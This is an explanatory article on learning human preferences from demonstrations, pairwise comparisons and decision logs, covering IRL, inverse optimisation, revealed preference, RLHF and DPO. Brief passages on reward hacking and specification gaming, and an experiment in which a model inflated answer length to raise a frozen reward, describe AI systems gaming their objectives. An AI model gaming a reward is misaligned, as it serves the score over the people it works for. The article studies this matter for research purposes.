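# Learning human preferences from decisions, pairwise comparisons and expert demonstrations

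## What are the three ways of learning preferences from choices?

In artificial intelligence, preference learning means estimating what people want from what they do or say, so that a machine can act on the estimate. A navigation service might estimate how much its drivers dislike tolls, and a company that trains a chatbot might estimate which answers its users find helpful. The evidence comes in three main kinds: demonstrations, in which a machine records a skilled person performing the task; comparisons, in which someone says which of two options is better; and logs of decisions that people made for their own purposes. Researchers in different fields developed the methods for each kind, and the methods make different assumptions about the people who supply the data.

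The obvious alternative is to write the goal down as a formula that gives every outcome a score, as engineers often do. Operations researchers call this formula an objective function. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, it is called a reward function. This approach works for toy problems but mostly has not worked for driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a formula would have to contain: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' comfort, and the effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must measure each item and then combine them into one number, with weights that may differ by region or manufacturer.

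Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 published papers on self-driving and found that most failed basic checks, such as whether they rank two drives the same way people do when people agree. In 13 of the 19, the designers rewarded habits they associated with good driving, such as staying in one lane, when they should have rewarded good outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes counts against a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

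A machine that optimises a flawed formula tends to exploit the flaw. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the tendency in eight settings, five of which are unrelated to coding. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups, those where the score itself is wrong and those where the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or loophole.

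Inferring preferences from people helps only with the first group. Data about drivers won't fix a bug in a driving simulator, for example. A machine will still optimise the inferred goal, so an error in it can do as much harm as an error in a goal written by a designer. Advocates sometimes overstate the case for inference, which is that people are often better at making a trade-off than at stating how they weigh its parts. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which people can do without being able to write down how they weigh speed against safety.

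### One driver, three routes

Suppose a driver can get to work in three ways. Route A takes 30 minutes and is free. Route B takes 20 minutes and costs 4 euros. Route C takes 15 minutes and costs 12 euros. She picks the route with the lowest total cost, where

cost = minutes + λ × toll in euros.

The number λ is how many minutes she would spend to save one euro. A λ of 3 values an hour of her time at 20 euros; a λ of 1 values it at 60. She knows her λ, at least in the sense that she acts on it. The observer does not, and wants to find it out. Going forwards, from λ to the route, is simple arithmetic:

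| Route | Minutes | Toll (euros) | Cost if λ = 0.5 | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| C | 15 | 12 | 21 | 27 | 51 |
| Route taken | | | C | B | A |

Preference learning works backwards from choices to preferences, and the method depends on what data the observer has. Suppose the driver takes B on Tuesday morning.

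The observer can record that trip as a demonstration, which is a sequence of states (where the car is) and actions (what the driver does there) from someone the observer assumes is good at the task. The sequence might be turning onto the toll road at the first junction, paying 4 euros at the gate, and leaving for the city centre at the interchange. The usual method for such data is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain the sequence.

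Getting a pairwise comparison from the same trip requires asking the driver a question. When she parks, an app shows her the route she just took, B, beside route A and asks which is better. She taps B. The app records only "B over A", with nothing about route C. A developer can use many such answers to train a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes to match people's answers.

The third record is the simplest, containing only the circumstances (three roads open, with these times and tolls) and the decision (B). The driver was going to work, not answering questions about her preferences or demonstrating how to drive. Computer scientists call such data unlabelled because it includes no statement of what she preferred or why. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) considers a commercial version, in which a rideshare platform suggests a path, the driver takes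 a different one that she believes is better, and the platform records the paths drivers take. The method for such logs is inverse optimisation (IO). It treats the decision as the solution to an optimisation problem, called the forward problem, with known constraints and unknown weights, and looks for weights that would make the decision optimal or nearly so. For the driver choosing among three roads, the forward problem is "minimise minutes plus λ times toll over A, B and C".

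### What the observer has to assume

None of the three records contains λ, so an observer needs further ingredients to infer it. Most disputes in this field are about one of these ingredients.

The *preference weights* are the unknown numbers that say how much a person cares about each feature of an outcome. Here the features are minutes and euros. Doubling both weights would not change the driver's ranking of the routes, so the example fixes the weight on minutes at 1 and leaves only λ to find. Abbeel and Ng likewise assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and Lin and colleagues assume the same form for the cost their drivers minimise. The observer has to pick the features beforehand, so if the driver takes B because it passes her daughter's school, no value of λ will capture that reason.

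The *choice set* is the list of options the observer believes the person was choosing from. There is little doubt about it in a pairwise comparison, because both options were on the screen, but an observer working from a log of trips has to assume what the options were. A driver who has never heard of route C was choosing between the other two routes, even if the map shows all three.

The *behavioural model* is the rule that links preferences to behaviour. "She always takes the cheapest route, counting λ" is one such rule, and a strict one: a single absent-minded morning contradicts it. The usual way to relax it is to suppose that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this as the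 most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning and alignment research. For the routes, where value is cost with a minus sign, it reads

P(route) ∝ exp(−β × cost).

The parameter β sets how reliably the driver picks the best route. At β = 0 she picks each route with probability 1/3. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2 she takes B on 54% of mornings, C on 30% and A on 16%. At β = 1 she takes B on 95%. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the strict rule. The model also implies that the odds between two routes do not depend on which others are available, so if the city closes route C, the odds of A against B at β = 0.2 stay at 16 to 54. Researchers have applied the same formula to stated comparisons as well as actions, and later generalised it to many other kinds of human input under the name reward-rational choice. The formula is a convenient assumption, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues,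 among others, think people systematically violate it.

*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true preferences. Often it would not. A driver with λ = 1 takes B, and so does a driver with λ = 2 (her costs are 30, 28 and 39). If both always take their lowest-cost route, watching them for a thousand mornings on these three roads would not distinguish them, though changing the tolls might. The same problem arises in every branch of the subject. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000), which set out the first IRL algorithms, calls it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour and the method needs an extra rule to choose among them. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as central to inverse optimisation too.

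*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the behavioural model and how people actually choose. It is a different problem, and a worse one in practice, because more data do not expose it. Suppose the driver's employer refunds her tolls, so she takes C every morning. An observer who thinks she pays for herself will conclude that she hardly minds tolls, become more confident of this with each trip, and recommend 12-euro roads on her days off, when she does pay for herself.

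### Where the methods come from

Economists were the first to study how to learn preferences from choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson introduced what became revealed preference theory. He wanted to base the theory of demand on purchases alone and free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes on the subject). By 1947, he accepted that the revealed preference and utility approaches could complement each other. His idea is now used mainly to infer utilities from behaviour.

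Revealed preference theory is built around an exact test, proved by Sydney Afriat in 1967, of whether any utility function could explain what a shopper buys at different prices. Suppose apples cost 2 euros and pears 1, and she buys two apples for 4 euros when two pears would have cost 2. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two pears for 4 euros when two apples would have cost 2. Each week she pays more for the bundle she rejects in the other week. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out preference cycles like this one, whatever their length.

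Afriat's theorem, as Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out, says that the absence of such cycles is all it takes. Write pₖ for the prices on occasion k and xₖ for the bundle that the shopper bought. The purchases fit some utility function exactly when one can find numbers uₖ (the utility of each bundle) and positive multipliers mₖ such that, for every pair of occasions s and k,

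uₛ ≤ uₖ + mₖ pₖ · (xₛ − xₖ).

N purchases give N² linear inequalities in 2N unknowns, which a computer can solve as a linear program. The solution also gives a utility function that fits the data. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₖ + mₖ pₖ · (x − xₖ) over all occasions k.

Any increasing transformation of that function fits equally well, so Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate of a utility function is not useful here and that the method should return a set of functions. He also points out that the economist's procedure first tests whether the person is maximising anything and only then works out what, whereas classical IRL assumes from the start that the person is maximising something.

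Operations researchers approached the problem through optimisation. According to *Inverse Optimization*, a survey by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), some of the earliest work was about roads. In 1992 Burton and Toint estimated the costs of the links in a network from the paths people took, by requiring each chosen path to cost no more than any alternative. Listing every alternative soon becomes impractical, but in 2001 Ahuja and Orlin showed that when the forward problem is a linear program, the inverse problem can be one too, which removes the need for a list. Analysts have since applied the method to electricity consumption and medical treatment as well as travel.

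Control engineers had their own version for systems that change over time. *Behavior Learning (BL)* (2026) traces it to Kalman in 1964 and treats IRL as its descendant within machine learning. Pairwise comparisons entered reinforcement learning later, with work by Akrour and colleagues in 2014 and Christiano and colleagues in 2017. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, all of these methods rest on the economists' assumption that people act, more or less, to maximise some quantity, so their choices show what they want.

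### Two claimed differences

The three approaches have common origins, but Lin and colleagues, whose method learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate, claim that their work differs from earlier preference learning in two ways. First, they learn from solutions to an optimisation model, whereas IRL learns from state-action trajectories and comparison-based methods learn from labelled preferences. Second, they want to extract what they call "common wisdom" from the decisions of many people, who need not be experts, rather than train a machine to imitate an expert. Their aim is for others to find the resulting advice acceptable and follow it.

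There are reasons to doubt the first claim as it stands. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) describes IRL as an inverse optimisation problem, as does Krishnamurthy, and Chan and colleagues classify IRL as the branch of inverse optimisation for large sequential problems. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, each decision is a shortest path through a network, which is also a sequence of turns at junctions. The driver's Tuesday trip can likewise be recorded as one decision or as a sequence of turns.

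The second claim is harder to judge. Early inverse optimisation assumed that the decisions it observed were optimal, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption about people is at least as strong as the one IRL makes. The Boltzmann model also lets IRL tolerate many mistakes, though this may still differ from learning from a crowd whose members see the roads differently. The following sections test both claims against what each method does with its data, beginning with expert demonstrations.

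## What can be learned from an expert's demonstrations?

To infer a reward from a recorded trip, an observer first has to describe what else the driver could have done. Nearly all IRL methods use a Markov decision process (MDP) for this. An MDP lists the states the driver can be in and the actions open to her in each. It gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and it assigns a reward R(s) to every state. It also includes a starting state and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

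A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the discounted total reward that someone who follows it can expect:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a complete MDP, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest value. In IRL, the observer has everything in the MDP except the reward, plus either the expert's whole policy or a set of recorded trajectories, and looks for a reward R that would explain the expert's behavior.

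The driver's morning can be modelled as a small MDP with two decisions. At the first junction, she can take the free road (route A) or the toll road. The toll road leads to an interchange, where she can leave for the city centre (route B) or stay on and pay another 8 euros (route C). Her reward is the negative of her cost. Nothing is random and the trip is short, so the example needs no discounting.

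### Optimality inequalities and margins

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start from the idea that an optimal demonstrator could not do better by switching to another action in any state. For every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from Bellman's condition that an optimal action maximises the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The reward now is the same whatever she does next, so it drops out. Since V is a linear function of R, the inequalities are linear in R too. Dong lists IRL as a case of inverse optimisation, with inequalities of this kind as its constraints.

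A trip on route B gives two inequalities. At the first junction, B must cost no more than A, so 20 + 4λ ≤ 30 and λ is at most 2.5. At the interchange, B must cost no more than C, so 20 + 4λ ≤ 15 + 12λ and λ is at least 0.625.

That leaves a wide range, and the general problem is worse, because R = 0 satisfies every inequality. If nothing matters to the driver, every route is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide gap, and for small rewards over large ones:

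maximise Σₛ (gap between the expert's action and the best alternative in s) − κ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to the inequalities and a cap on the size of R. Like Afriat's test, this is a linear program.

The choice of tie-break can change the inferred λ even when the data are the same. On the driver's roads, the two gaps are 10 − 4λ at the junction and 8λ − 5 at the interchange. Their sum, 5 + 4λ, grows with λ, so maximizing it without the size penalty raises λ to its upper limit of 2.5. At that value she would be indifferent between A and B, an odd conclusion about someone who has just chosen B. Making the smaller gap as large as possible instead gives λ = 1.25, with B better than either alternative by 5 minutes. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, notes that different studies have used different secondary objectives, depending on the application.

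Real drivers also contradict themselves. Suppose the observer logs 20 trips, 15 on B, 4 on C and 1 on A. The trip on A requires λ to be at least 2.5 and the trips on C require it to be at most 0.625, so no value fits them all. In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich dealt with this by borrowing an idea from support vector machines, a standard method for classifying data. They let each demonstration break the rules at a price:

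minimise ½‖w‖² + c Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·f(pathᵢ) ≥ w·f(other path) + loss(other path) − ξᵢ, for every other path.

Here w contains the preference weights, and f(path) gives the path's total minutes and euros. The loss is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstrated path, so the demonstrated path must score better than those by a wider margin. The slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 is the amount by which trip i may fall short of the required margin, and c sets how heavily slack is penalized.

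The program always has a solution, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) argues that it has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. According to the paper, this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the model leaves out part of the situation.

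### Matching averages

An expert's demonstrations can be consistent with many different rewards. Abbeel and Ng showed that a machine can do as well as the expert without working out which of these rewards the expert is pursuing.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), then the value of a policy depends only on the discounted feature totals it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], so that value = w·μ(π).

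Abbeel and Ng call μ the policy's feature expectations. The driver's 20 trips average 19.5 minutes and 5.40 euros. Any other way of driving with those averages has the same cost per trip as hers, 19.5 + 5.4λ, whatever λ is. If two policies' feature expectations are within ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats these steps until the margin is below ε. The output can be a mixture, in which the machine picks one policy from the collection at random before it starts acting.

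Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends, and that with k features a sample of

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories is enough to get within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 1,750 trips for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may do.

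The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's performance, so if she drives badly, the machine will drive about as badly. Abbeel and Ng assume that she tries to optimise her reward "without necessarily succeeding". If the features leave out part of what she cares about, the loss grows in proportion to what is left out.

Matching averages works less well for predicting what people will do. Suppose a fourth road took 25 minutes and cost 2 euros. A driver who always took it would have the same averages as one who alternated between A and B, and the method gives no basis for predicting one behaviour over the other. This ambiguity was Ziebart and colleagues' main objection to the method.

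### Maximum entropy

Their own solution applies the tie-break to behaviour. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution that still matches the averages, so that it expresses no preference among paths beyond what the data require. Solving that constrained problem gives

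P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers θ that enforce the averages also serve as the reward weights.

This is the Boltzmann formula again, derived from a principle about what an observer should assume rather than from a theory of how people make mistakes. For the driver, θ is −β for minutes and −βλ for euros. Doubling both weights now makes her choose the best route more reliably, so the scale of the weights reflects how consistent her choices are.

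With λ = 1, the totals for routes A, B and C are 30, 24 and 27. If β is 0.5 per minute, the exponentials relative to B are e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 for A, 1 for B and e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.223 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.273, gives probabilities of 3.9%, 78.6% and 17.5%.

To fit the weights, the observer makes the recorded trips as likely as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood has a simple form, the recorded average features minus the averages the model predicts. Holding β at 0.5 and starting from a guess of λ = 2, the search on the 20 logged trips goes like this:

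| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average toll (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, λ = 2 | 26.8% | 72.9% | 0.3% | 2.95 |
| Model, λ = 1 | 3.9% | 78.6% | 17.5% | 5.25 |
| Model, λ = 0.97 | 3.6% | 77.0% | 19.4% | 5.41 |
| Recorded trips | 5% | 75% | 20% | 5.40 |

At λ = 2, the model predicts that she pays much less in tolls than she does, so the observer lowers λ until the predicted and actual averages agree, at about λ = 0.97. The stray trips on A and C, which made the inequalities contradict each other, now help to estimate λ.

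A real road network has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials road by road, and then forwards from the start to find how often the model's paths would include each road. When each action has only one possible outcome, any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global optimum.

Some rival methods applied the exponential rule at each junction separately instead of to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if all three routes are equally good for the driver, applying the rule at each junction assigns half the trips to A and a quarter each to B and C, only because the toll road forks later on.

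A formula that favours better whole paths also goes wrong when outcomes are random, because it treats luck as choice. For example, a driver who happens to meet green lights has a better trip, but she didn't choose the lights. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL corrects this by letting each choice depend only on what the driver has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

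Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 trips outside the training set. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 75.3% for the maximum-margin method with slack. The improvement is statistically significant but modest, and on 47% of trips the prediction missed more than a tenth of the real route.

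### What the method asks of the demonstrator

The original inequalities require a demonstrator who never makes a mistake. Maximum entropy allows mistakes, provided that they become exponentially rarer as they get worse. At β = 0.5, the driver should be about 20 times as likely to take the best route as one that is 6 minutes worse. A driver who takes A every Friday out of habit does not fit that pattern. A consistent bias is a bigger problem, because the method mistakes it for a preference.

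*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose optimally and that their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they care about. Maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of this model, so the same formula fits both a driver who makes mistakes and one who has reasons the observer can't see. A company can ignore this difference when it predicts traffic, but not when it advises drivers, because its advice should correct their mistakes and respect their reasons.

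The demonstrator must also know the same things as the observer. The probabilities in the MDP represent her beliefs about where each action leads, but in practice the observer takes them from a map. Suppose the driver takes A because she heard on the radio that an accident has blocked the toll road. An observer who hasn't heard the report concludes that her λ is at least 2.5. The observer would conclude the same if she was wrong about the accident.

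The expert's reward also has to stay the same while the observer collects the data. Ziebart and colleagues estimated one set of weights for all 25 drivers, at all times of day and for every destination. That gave them enough data to fit the model, but a driver who is late for a fare presumably cares more about saving time than one going home. The discount factor has to be constant too, and the observer has to know it. If a commuter declines to buy an annual toll pass, the observer can't tell from her refusal whether she dislikes tolls or gives little weight to the time she would save next autumn.

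Finally, the expert should be acting for her own purposes, not demonstrating for an observer. A driving instructor who wants to teach roundabouts will go out of her way to find some, and an observer who assumes she chose the route for herself will conclude that she likes them. This assumption fits poorly with the usual argument for IRL. Abbeel and Ng introduce the idea with someone teaching a young adult to drive by demonstration, and that person is driving in order to teach.

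Neither feature matching nor maximum entropy requires the demonstrator to be an expert. But both model all the trips as coming from one driver with one set of weights, so they can't represent a group of drivers who want different things.

### Copying the behaviour and recovering the reward

A machine can also learn from demonstrations without any notion of reward. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state. The observer must assume that the expert's actions are worth copying, but not that she maximises anything.

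The drawback of cloning is that errors compound. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats a well-known result that the possible loss grows with the square of the task's length. One mistake can take the machine into a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and may keep making mistakes until the end. If it makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in states like those the expert visited, and the task has 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps can be as high as 0.001 × 100², or 10. If it could always recover at once, the number would be 0.1. Driving mistakes are often recoverable, since a missed turn usually leads to another road, so the actual loss may be far below the worst case.

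Feature matching reduces the problem because the machine practises in the MDP and can learn to recover from its own mistakes. But it is still a form of copying. The weights it finds are a means of reproducing the expert's average feature values, and its guarantee covers only the environment in which she gave the demonstrations.

A correct reward is useful when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change probably makes a copied policy unusable, while the reward can still be used. Suppose the city closes route B. A clone trained on a driver who always took B has no data for choosing between the remaining routes, but an observer who knows that her λ is 1 can recommend C, which costs her 27, compared with 30 for A.

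A driver with λ = 2 also takes B every day, but she would want A if B were closed. An observer can copy her without telling these cases apart, but to recover the reward, the observer must separate what she wants from what she believes and from the mistakes she makes. Her trips reflect all three, so the observer has to rely on a behavioural model to separate them, and any error in that model leads to an error in the inferred reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can help to tell such cases apart.

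### Written answers as demonstrations

Developers now apply the same methods to language models, using well-written answers as demonstrations. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition as appending that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on such answers, is behaviour cloning, because it makes the model more likely to produce each token of the demonstration given the ones before it.

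Sun and van der Schaar also wanted a reward. They fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained a classifier to tell the fine-tuned version's answers from the original's, and used the classifier's confidence as the score. A more obvious approach is to train the classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. But the demonstrator and the learner usually differ in many irrelevant ways, such as favourite verbs or formatting, and the classifier can succeed by spotting those. When both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, the difference is more likely to be about quality.

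They tested the reward by having the fine-tuned model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged the selected answers more helpful than the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones 93% of the time and less helpful 3% of the time. With the older GPT-2, the corresponding figures for harmlessness were 68% and 18%. Answers selected by a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons did about as well. Compared with those, the answers selected by the demonstration-based reward won 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness. GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favored answers in its own style.

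In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued against the standard practice of using demonstrations only for fine-tuning and comparisons only for training the reward model. They expected a reward estimated from both to be more accurate, and reported large gains on language and robot-control tasks.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, returned to demonstrations alone. They look for the reward r under which the best policy makes the demonstrations most likely, where "best" includes a penalty for straying from a reference model. That policy is

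π(answer | prompt) ∝ π_ref(answer | prompt) × exp(r(prompt, answer)),

which is the maximum-entropy formula with the reference model's habits as a starting point. The gradient also has the form that Ziebart and colleagues found, demonstrations minus the model's own output. In practice, Zeng and colleagues pair each demonstration with an answer from the current model, label the demonstration as the better one, train a reward model on the pairs, improve the language model against it, and repeat.

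In the first of two experiments, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise posts from 10,000 demonstrations by a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. Its summaries beat the larger model's 24% of the time after fine-tuning and 33% after the rounds of inverse reinforcement learning. In the second, Mistral 7B learned from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. The main method compared was SPIN, which also pairs demonstrations with the model's own answers but trains no separate reward model.

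| | Fine-tuning only | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | IRL, round 1 | IRL, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 5.37 | 6.16 | 3.29 | 6.33 | 6.60 |
| Reward accuracy (RewardBench) | 55.9% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |
| Reward accuracy, safety questions only | 62.2% | 61.7% | 52.0% | 50.2% | 48.9% |

RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The IRL reward improved a great deal overall, but it did no better than chance on safety questions, possibly because ordinary helpful dialogues contain few examples of what to refuse. The summarising experiment also weakens the claim in the paper's subtitle, *Alignment Without Explicit Human Preferences*, because the larger Pythia model that produced the demonstrations had been trained on human comparisons, so the demonstrations already reflected human preferences.

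A more recent method, PARED, gives up some accuracy for a reward that people can read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the answer's length, and its mix of topics. A simple classifier learns which combinations distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers, and its output is the reward. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge, also a language model, preferred to the original model's, excluding ties.

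| Training | Qwen 3B, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen 3B, 500 demonstrations | Gemma 4B, 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% |

Adding an inferred reward to fine-tuning helped in each case, but using the inferred reward alone did worse than fine-tuning when Qwen had plenty of demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues also rewarded the fine-tuned models directly for helpfulness and harmlessness, with no weights learned from demonstrations. This scored 73.8% on Qwen, which was worse than PARED, but 75.9% on Gemma, which was much better, so it isn't clear how much the demonstrations contribute to the reward.

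When the researchers fitted the classifier once and then froze it, Qwen's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 and the win rate fell to 58.1%. The reward was readable, so the cause was easy to find in the classifier's weights. The classifier had learned to score longer answers as more expert, and Qwen got a higher reward by writing longer ones. Refitting the classifier during training kept the answers near 650 tokens. With length removed from the features, the frozen classifier worked almost as well as the refitted one.

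According to Wiliński and colleagues, other recent methods combine a similar classifier with automatic checks of correctness, or match average features inside a language model's own representations, much as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. Despite their paper's title, Wiliński and colleagues took their demonstrations from GPT-5.1 and, in a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2. They acknowledge this as a limitation. It is unclear whether the method would work as well with answers written by people, who vary more and make different mistakes.

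## What can be learned from asking which of two options is better?

Many people who could not write a good summary can still tell which of two summaries is better. Pairwise comparisons rely on this ability. Judges don't perform the task, so they don't need to be good at it, and they can answer with one tap on a screen. But people don't produce these comparisons in everyday life, so a developer has to choose the pairs, find the judges and pay them.

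### From answers to scores

If the driver never makes mistakes, her tap on B rather than A shows only that λ is at most 2.5. Asking her to compare B with C as well would narrow λ only to the range that a single trip on route B already gave.

The standard model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, allows for mistakes. It gives every option a score r and sets

P(B over A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_B − r_A),

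where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. This is the Boltzmann formula with only two options in the choice set, and the driver's score for a route is −β times its cost. At λ = 1, B beats A by 6 minutes. If β is 0.5 per minute, she prefers B with probability σ(3), or 0.95. If β is 0.1, the probability is σ(0.6), or 0.65.

Oddly, her mistakes help the observer. Suppose the app asks many times, and she picks B over A 65% of the time and B over C 57% of the time. The log-odds of those answers are about 0.6 and 0.3, which gives two equations:

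β(10 − 4λ) = 0.6 and β(8λ − 5) = 0.3.

The only solution is λ = 1 and β = 0.1. Because the judge makes errors, we can calculate her exact λ. If she made none, we could only place it between 0.625 and 2.5. This extra precision comes from assuming that errors follow the logistic curve. With a different curve, the same percentages would give a different λ.

To fit scores to a whole set of comparisons, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most likely. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum to minimise:

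loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

For language models, r(x, y) is a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score. The loss on a pair of answers is 0.69 if their scores are equal, 0.05 if the winner scores higher by 3, and 3.05 if the loser scores higher by 3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the network gets wrong. This procedure recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in its review of the statistical literature.

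Pairwise comparisons reveal at most the differences between answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another, so the reward model can rank two bad answers without indicating that both are bad.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, then collect comparisons between its answers and train a reward model on them, and finally train the language model to produce answers that score well. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective of the last step as

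maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the language model being trained and π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives, and it grows as the two models become more different. The coefficient τ, which most papers call β, sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, training could lead the model to give answers unlike any that the judges compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers may be meaningless.

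The usual algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimisation, needs another network to estimate the expected reward. Newer algorithms such as GRPO omit this network, but they still have to generate and score new answers throughout training.

### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, it is the formula that Zeng and colleagues used with demonstrations, with τ and the scaling constant Z written out:

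π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all answers.

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this back into the objective turns it into

τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are the same, so the best possible model is π*.

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there log Z cancels:

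P(y_w over y_l) = σ( τ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − τ log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded comparisons. It is the reward-model loss again, with the language model's own probabilities in place of the score.

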